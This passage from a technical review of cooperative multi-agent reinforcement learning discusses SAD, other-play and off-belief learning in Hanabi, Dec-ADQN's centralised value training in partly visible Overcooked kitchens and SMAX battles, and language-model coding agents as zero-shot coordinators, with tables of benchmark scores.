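Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the conflict by having each agent select two actions per turn during training. The first is the epsilon-greedy action, which the game carries out. The second is the greedy action, which the agent would have taken without exploring. It does not affect the game, but teammates receive it as an extra input on the next step.

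In the example, the partner might discard a card at random instead of hinting "green". The player sees the discard but also receives "hint green" as the greedy action, so it can still infer that its card is playable. The belief then has no terms with ε, even though the team continues to explore.

The simplified action decoder (SAD) needs centralised training because an agent can't see its partner's greedy action, which exists only inside the partner's network, by watching the game. Trained agents no longer explore, so the action everyone sees is the greedy one, and each agent can copy it into the extra input without centralised play.

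Hu and Foerster first tried this in a two-step card game. Two players each privately draw one of two cards. The first player chooses one of three actions, and the second sees that action before choosing its own. Always choosing the second action earns 8 points whatever the cards, but a team that uses the first action to reveal the first player's card can earn 10. Tabular independent Q-learners (IQL) averaged about 9.5 over 100 runs, so many of them had learned to communicate. Adding the greedy action as an input raised the average to 9.97.

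### Scores with training partners

In Hanabi itself, all the learners had recurrent networks with shared weights, so IQL again includes a mild form of centralised training. SAD also used the summed team value from VDN, which makes VDN the right comparison for judging the extra input. These are the averages over 13 training runs:

| Players | IQL | VDN | SAD | Perfect games, IQL | Perfect games, VDN | Perfect games, SAD |
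|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 | 23.83 | 23.87 | 44% | 45% | 48% |
| 3 | 23.02 | 23.71 | 23.69 | 26% | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 21.99 | 23.03 | 23.27 | 10% | 24% | 29% |
| 5 | 20.60 | 21.18 | 22.06 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The gap between IQL and SAD grows from a tenth of a point with two players to about one and a half points with five. With three and four players, most of SAD's lead comes from VDN's shared error. Hu and Foerster point out that an independent learner's target takes the best next action only for the learner itself, so it still includes the other players' exploratory moves. Larger teams make more of these moves between one of the learner's turns and the next.

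The extra input clearly helped only with five players, where SAD beat VDN by 0.88 points. Hu and Foerster also report significant gains with two and four players, but those leads are small compared with the published standard errors. In the best four-player runs, SAD scored 23.81 and VDN scored 23.79. The gains may be small partly because random exploration did little to obscure partners' intended moves. Exploration rates ranged from 10% down to almost zero across the parallel games, so most games contained few random moves.

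Better engineering made a larger difference than centralised training. A feed-forward DQN from the original benchmark scored 20.64 with two players and 15.26 with five, while the best recurrent IQL runs scored 23.97 and 21.29. The newer learners also trained on far more games, so the gain may not be due to memory alone.

The learners score lower in larger teams even though the players have enough information to do better. Hand-written strategies score almost 25 with three to five players by making one hint encode something for every teammate at once, as the prisoners do in the hats riddle. The learners apparently never found such a code. A hint in a new code is useless until teammates respond to it, and they have no reason to respond until someone uses it consistently.

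This can stop learners even in very small games. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) tested tabular methods on six tiny games of this kind, with 32 runs each. IQL solved three, and hysteretic Q-learning, VDN and SAD each solved four. Q-learning solved all six when it worked from the information all players share and chose each player's complete rule for turning private cards into actions. This allowed it to change a signal and its interpretation together. The number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of possible hands, so this exact approach is impractical in full Hanabi.

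### The best scores since 2024

Value learners' scores have improved little since then. The replay-free learner from Gallici and colleagues trains about four times as fast as an earlier recurrent system and uses 250 gigabytes less memory, but it scores 24 points with two players, no higher than SAD's best. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) reports competitive scores for R3D2, a recurrent value learner that reads the game as text and can play with any number of partners.

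Policy learners now score much higher. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained independent PPO to 24.51, 24.76, 24.59 and 24.09 points with two, three, four and five players. PPO's five-player score is 3.5 points above IQL's average, so independent training alone can't explain IQL's low score. But the two studies used different software and amounts of training, so the gap can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

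As of November 2026, the agents in Fan and Farina's *Field-Time Transformers* (2026) hold the record, with scores of 24.78, 24.96, 24.95 and 24.86. Their policy learner uses a centralised value estimate during training. With five players, they outscore Ataraxos, the system from *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), which scores 24.41 even though it searches for better moves during play.

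Gallici and colleagues did not need a recurrent network for Hanabi, since the standard observation already lists what past hints have revealed about each card. Fan and Farina found that a version of their network without access to earlier steps still beat two recurrent networks. Giving it that history improved it further, presumably because the order of hints and plays carries information that the list omits.

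### Scores with strangers

All these scores come from self-play, in which agents play with their training partners. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, as in the joint policy correlation test for laser tag. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) did this with 12 SAD agents of four slightly different network designs. The average score was 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play, a loss of 89%, compared with 72% on the largest laser-tag map. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

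The problem also occurs outside SAD and value learning. The score of independent PPO with an ordinary amount of exploration fell from 24.51 to 15.45 points with two players, and from more than 24 points to 0.3 with four and five players.

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in the same paper, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. For example, two strangers must pull the same one of ten levers to get a reward. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. The nine look alike, so strangers who choose among them match only one time in nine, and they do better to pull the tenth. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so other-play relabels them at random for each player in every training game. A code such as "red means play your first card" then stops working, because the partner may see red as blue. The designer has to know which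 things are interchangeable. Some private codes also survive, such as one agent's use of a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Off-belief learning changes how an independent Q-learner interprets past moves. A separate network first learns to guess the player's hidden cards as if all earlier moves had been random, so a "green" hint means only that the card is green. For each move, the learner draws a possible hand from these guesses, simulates the move and the partner's reply, and uses the result as its Q-learning target. The simulated reply comes from the current policy, so the Q-values still reflect sensible future play. A second level repeats the training with beliefs based on first-level agents, and each later level builds on the one before. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given starting policy and amount of randomness, each level has only one solution. Separate runs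 should therefore arrive at the same conventions.

The table shows two-player scores. "Card prediction" is an extra training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable or safe to discard.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |
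| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Independent PPO, low randomness | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Independent PPO, high randomness | 24.48 | 24.45 |

At level 1, a team scores almost 21 without conventions. The remaining levels add about three points in both columns, so separately trained agents can learn compatible conventions.

Cross-play scores are also a limited guide to how well agents play with humans. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. When paired with an agent that imitates human games, level 4 off-belief agents scored 16.76 and SAD agents scored 0.83.

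### Noise as a remedy

The last row of the table comes from a much simpler change. Forkel and colleagues increased the bonus that PPO gives for acting randomly during training, and had the trained agents always take their most probable action. They proved that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy when policies are stored as tables and trained on exact gradients.

SAD removes the noise that blurs agents' messages so that they can learn each other's signals more easily, but that noise also makes it harder for agents to settle on an arbitrary code. SAD's clean signals may therefore have contributed to its poor cross-play, although nobody in these studies ran the same test on plain IQL with matching networks.

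The remedy doesn't work everywhere. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only with so much randomness that the agents couldn't learn to play well. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) found that the gap stayed open in a card-alignment game at every setting tested. In level-based foraging, the gap became small but never quite closed.

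Results from R3D2 suggest that the way an agent represents the game matters too. Sudhakar and colleagues trained it by ordinary self-play, and it did about as well in two-player cross-play as in self-play. They think this is because two positions that differ only in colour have nearly the same text description, so the network tends to treat them alike. R3D2 also reads each possible action as text, and a version that read the observations as text but had a fixed list of actions did worse in cross-play. With only three runs per method, R3D2 might have avoided incompatible conventions partly by luck.

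Agents in a cross-play test usually share the same code, whereas real strangers would come from different developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this makes the test too easy. They trained other-play agents for Yokai with 11 variants of PPO that all played reasonably well. Pairs from the same variant averaged 4.89 and pairs from different variants 4.85, so the usual test seems fair for these agents. It is still unclear whether the test is fair for Q-learning or off-belief learning. In the Hanabi experiments, other-play agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly across runs, but scores fell as the networks became more complex.

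### What seeing the action leaves open

An independent learner in Hanabi can see its partner's move, but it still needs to know the partner's policy to work out what the move implies about the hidden cards.

In the earlier example, a green hint raised the chance that the card was playable from 20% to 96%. A partner from another training run might use the same hint for cards that are safe to discard. The agent would see the same hint after the same history, play the card and lose a life. SAD's agents had memory, but they trained with one partner policy at a time. Centralised training gave them more precise information about that policy but no experience of any other.

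## Partly visible kitchens: a centralised evaluator as teacher for independent value networks

VDN and QMIX build the team's value out of the agents' own values, which limits the team values they can learn. *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN* (Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues, 2026) proposes Dec-ADQN, which learns the two in separate networks. A central network receives the full state and every agent's history and action, and learns the team value with no restriction on its form. Each agent also has its own recurrent network, which sees only that agent's history and learns from the central network's estimates. The team needs the central network only during training.

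### The same target for every network

Write U(h, s, a) for the central network's value when the agents' histories are h, the state is s and the joint action is a. The training target is

y = r + γ U(h′, s′, a′)

where r is the team reward and a′ is the joint action on the next step, made up of the action that each agent's own network ranks highest. The central network's loss is

½ ( y − U(h, s, a) )²

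and the loss for agent i's network is

½ ( y − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) )²

Both losses have the same target, y, and differ only in the network's inputs. An agent's network doesn't receive everything that y depends on, so its error is lowest when it predicts the average y for the inputs it does receive.

The rescuers show what this average contains. Suppose the first rescuer hears a signal from the left and enters the left door, the partner follows its own signal, and splitting up scores −20. There are two possible states and two possible partner actions:

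| Victim | Partner enters | Probability | Central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.64 | 10 |
| Left | Right | 0.16 | −20 |
| Right | Left | 0.04 | −10 |
| Right | Right | 0.16 | −20 |

The rescuer's own value is the weighted average, −0.4. An independent Q-learner with the same partner arrives at the same value. This always happens in a one-step problem because there is no next step, so y equals r and the agent's loss is the same as an independent learner's. Dec-ADQN would leave the rescuers following their signals.

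The methods differ when there are later steps. An independent learner's target includes its estimate of future rewards, which is based on its limited view and reflects its partners' random exploration. Dec-ADQN instead uses the central network's estimate, which takes the true state into account and assumes that all agents stop exploring from the next step on. For example, if a cook puts an onion on a counter, the central network can distinguish a partner waiting on the other side from one at the far end of the kitchen.

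Unlike VDN, Dec-ADQN doesn't remove spurious rewards. The Fetch agent in the empty corridor would still have the reward for its partner's delivery in its target, and would have to average such rewards out over many samples, as an independent learner does.

### What the theorem guarantees

The method extends a single-agent method from *Asymmetric DQN for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* by Baisero, Daley and Amato (2022). They proved that an exact version, which uses tables instead of networks, finds the best policy available to an agent that can't see the state.

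The result for teams is weaker. Bhati and colleagues consider a finite problem and start from any joint policy. They compute its central values exactly and fit each agent's values to them exactly. One agent, picked at random, then switches to its highest-valued action after every history while the others keep their policies, and the process repeats. With its partners fixed, that agent faces a single-agent problem, so the switch can't lower the team's return. Since there are finitely many policies, the team ends at one that is person-by-person optimal, meaning that no agent can improve the return by changing only its own policy. In the climbing game, (b, b) is person-by-person optimal with a payoff of 7, although (a, a) gives 11.

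Practical training breaks most of these assumptions. Neural networks only approximate the values, the central network and the agents' networks learn at the same time, and all the agents change their behaviour together. Bhati and colleagues accept that steady improvement and convergence are no longer guaranteed. An agent's value should also average over its partners' current policies, but the samples were collected while the partners were exploring and, if they come from a replay memory, while the partners followed older policies.

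The theorem also doesn't explain why a central network should help. With exact values, each agent could learn the same numbers from its own experience, and agents taking turns would reach the same kind of policy without a central network. Baisero and colleagues make this point about their exact single-agent method, which has no significant advantage over the ordinary version and needs more memory and computation. Any benefit must come from learning faster or more accurately from limited data.

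### When central information misleads the agents

A central network can also do harm, for example if training assumes that the agents will act on information they don't have. Suppose the target in the two-agent tiger problem used the best joint action for the true state. After any step on which both agents listened, the target would include the reward for opening the treasure door next. Listening would then be worth −2 + 20 = 18, without discounting, even if the agents had heard contradictory growls. Dec-ADQN avoids this because the agents' own networks choose a′. Li, Zhao and colleagues call a related problem "asymmetric learning failure", in which agents learn to imitate a joint policy that observes more than they can.

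Another mistake is to give the central network the state but not the histories. *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) studies this in policy learners, whose central value estimates often use only the state. In its version of the tiger problem, both agents listen twice and then open the door that looks better. If each agent goes by its first growl when its two growls disagree, the team averages −16.2 per episode, because the agents often open different doors and receive a penalty of 100. But when both agents' first growls come from the right, the average is 13.9.

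A network that sees only the tiger's position must give all these cases the same value. By symmetry, that value is −16.2 whichever side the tiger is on, so any weighted average over the two sides is also −16.2 rather than 13.9. The estimate is therefore biased, and it can't reward the agents for gathering information because it doesn't change when they learn something.

Even an unbiased estimate can be noisier if it depends on the state. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a barista who doesn't know whether a client wants coffee or tea, and who earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. If both are equally likely, serving tea is worth 0 as far as the barista can tell. A network that receives the client's wish as input values it at 1 or −1, which averages to the correct 0 but is off by 1 every time. Lyu and colleagues proved that when state-based values are unbiased, the resulting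 policy updates are at least as noisy as those based on histories.

Using both the state and the histories removes the bias. In tests with 20 runs each, this combination clearly beat either input alone on the tiger problem, a box-pushing task and a cleaning task. In most of the StarCraft battles that Lyu and colleagues tried, the state alone worked best. They think this is because distant units rarely matter there, so the histories add little except outdated detail. Dec-ADQN's central network receives both inputs, so it avoids the bias but not the extra noise.

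### Five kitchens

In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The original research version, from 2019, shows both cooks the whole kitchen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, limited each cook's view, to a 5 × 5 square in their main experiments, and randomised the starting positions. Bhati and colleagues tested Dec-ADQN with a limited view on the five original layouts:

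- **Cramped Room** is a single small room where the cooks easily get in each other's way.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each cook everything needed to make soup alone, but each has a shorter route to different things.
- **Coordination Ring** has one narrow path around the kitchen, which both cooks must use.
- **Forced Coordination** separates the cooks. One has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the delivery point.
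- **Counter Circuit** has a long counter in the middle. Passing ingredients across it is faster than carrying them around.

They compared Dec-ADQN with IQL, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX over five runs each, with the same kind of individual agent network for every method. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks can largely work alone, every method except QMIX did well. Dec-ADQN led in the other three kitchens and often learned faster.

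The clearest difference was in Counter Circuit, where cooks trained with IQL, QMIX or QPLEX delivered no soup. Cooks trained with VDN delivered soup, but always by walking around the counter. Returns for Dec-ADQN varied widely because the cooks learned to pass ingredients across the counter in some runs and walked around it in others.

Bhati and colleagues argue that the central network can identify a useful combination of actions, such as a hand-over, even when neither cook can see its value, and that sums and monotonic mixtures struggle to represent such combinations. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the results well. Of the three decomposition methods, VDN can represent the fewest team values and QPLEX the most, yet only VDN delivered soup in Counter Circuit. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also tested decomposition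 in fully visible kitchens, with 20 runs per method. Its corrected version of QMIX did best on the same three harder layouts, but the Dec-ADQN comparison didn't include that version.

A cleaner test of central evaluation comes from policy learners, because IPPO and MAPPO differ mainly in what their value estimates can see. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained both in partly visible kitchens with separate networks for each agent and ten runs per condition. They also compared recurrent agents with memoryless ones. These are the median differences in return:

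| Layout | Gain from a centralised value estimate | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 8.1 | −25.6 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 46.9 | −20.0 |
| Coordination Ring | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 34.7 | −6.3 |
| Counter Circuit | 34.1 | −8.8 |

With a centralised estimate, the cooks delivered between one and a half and two and a half more soups on four of the layouts. The largest gain was in Asymmetric Advantages, where a cook needs its partner least, so better teamwork can't fully explain the gains. The centralised estimate may help each cook learn its own job when much of the kitchen is out of sight.

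Memory brought no statistically reliable gain on any of these layouts or on six newer ones. A better learner than the ones tested might make more use of memory, but it would still be worth running Dec-ADQN without its recurrent layers before crediting those layers with any of its success.

Independent learning can also work well in partly visible kitchens. Gessler and colleagues' independent PPO agents, with shared weights and a recurrent layer, did at least as well in the partly visible versions of all five layouts as earlier agents had with full visibility. In Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages they kept two pots cooking at once. Bhati and colleagues reasonably left out policy learners to compare value-based methods with each other, but this means IQL's zero in Counter Circuit is a result about Q-learning in that setup, not about independence.

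The design of the network matters too. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn a sequence of 20 kitchens, also has a version with limited sight. *MEAL* reports that limiting sight reduced soup deliveries for both independent and centralised policy learners, but that a convolutional network, which is suited to processing grids, recovered most of the loss. At one difficulty level, agents with this network and limited sight did better than the original agents with full sight.

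### SMAX battles

Bhati and colleagues also used SMAX, a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft battles with a stronger scripted opponent. Their results depended on the type of battle.

IQL did poorly in battles between equal armies of mixed unit types, where agents had to learn which enemies were most dangerous to which of their own units, and to concentrate their fire. Dec-ADQN learned slightly more slowly than VDN in these battles but reached about the same win rate. When a team of marines faced a larger team of marines, IQL was strong and the decomposition methods struggled, while Dec-ADQN stayed competitive with IQL. Bhati and colleagues' explanation is that good play in these marine battles amounts to each marine choosing a sensible nearby target.

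The marine results reverse those from the original benchmark, where VDN and QMIX were far ahead of IQL on 10m_vs_11m. The map has the same name and units in SMAX, but the simulator, the opponent and the learners' settings are different, so a map's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it requires centralised training.

Two other maps required skills such as retreating between shots, and all the methods did about equally well on them. None solved 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

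Dec-ADQN lost to the decomposition methods on the two SMACv2-style maps, where unit types and starting positions are random. Bhati and colleagues suggest that each agent's value has to average over too many situations that look the same to the agent. This problem gets worse as the central values vary more. In the rescuers' table, these values have a standard deviation of 14, so even an average over 100 independent samples is typically off by about 1.4. Random unit types would add to the variation.

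To test this, they fixed either the unit types or the starting positions, and Dec-ADQN improved. As they point out, less randomness may help every method, so the test doesn't show that averaging is a particular weakness of Dec-ADQN. Reducing the randomness for VDN and QMIX as well would be more informative, because it would show whether the gap closes.

Among the policy learners, Tessera and colleagues found a higher median return for MAPPO than for IPPO on all three randomised SMAX maps they tested, so a central evaluator can be useful in such battles. MAPPO uses its central estimate to judge actions, but its agents never have to reproduce that estimate from their own histories. Dec-ADQN's agents do, and its difficulty may therefore come from this requirement.

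### Kitchens where one cook knows the recipe

Limiting the cooks' view doesn't by itself make the five layouts hard tests of coordination. Gessler and colleagues say that most of the layouts are small and that the cooks usually share a room. More importantly, neither cook has private knowledge that the other needs.

The first question was why agents from different training runs cooperate badly in the original, fully visible game. A small example used two independent Q-learners, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, one for each animal, and the bulb for the animal she saw lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the animal. The two don't need to agree on a code, but Bob still failed with unfamiliar Alices because he had only learned what the bulbs meant for the buttons his own partner usually pressed. A Bob trained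 with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was always right.

In the kitchens, too, many of the failures with strangers had come from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible habits. Gessler and colleagues started some of the cooks' training episodes from situations that had come up in games between strangers, but still trained the cooks only with their usual partners. The average score with strangers rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination.

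They then designed six layouts in which only one cook can see the current recipe, and a wrong dish loses 20 points. In the "grounded" layouts, that cook can give up points to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner. The "test-time" layouts have no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. In the "demo" layouts, the cook who sees the recipe can reveal it only by starting to cook it.

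Independent PPO agents did well with their training partners by inventing codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With strangers, they often delivered the wrong dish or stopped working. Starting from varied situations no longer solved the problem, nor did other-play or training against a population of partners.

The best results with strangers now come from programs that language models write. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave coding agents the rules of the game and asked for a policy that would work with independently written partners. The agents could test their programs only against copies of themselves, and each cook's program could use only its own observations and memory. The table compares the programs by Claude Fable 5.1, over six separate runs, with the earlier learners:

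| Layout | PPO with its training partner | PPO with strangers | Best earlier method with strangers | Claude Fable 5.1's programs with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 218 |
| Demo, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 196 |
| Demo, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 203 |

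On four of the six layouts, the programs scored higher with strangers than PPO agents did with their training partners, so limited sight doesn't prevent strangers from cooperating in these kitchens. The PPO agents failed because ordinary training rewards any convention that works with the current partner, whereas the coding agents' stated goal was to cooperate with independently written partners. Dec-ADQN would also reward a private convention, because its central network estimates how well the current team will do and neither of its two losses favours conventions that a stranger could understand.
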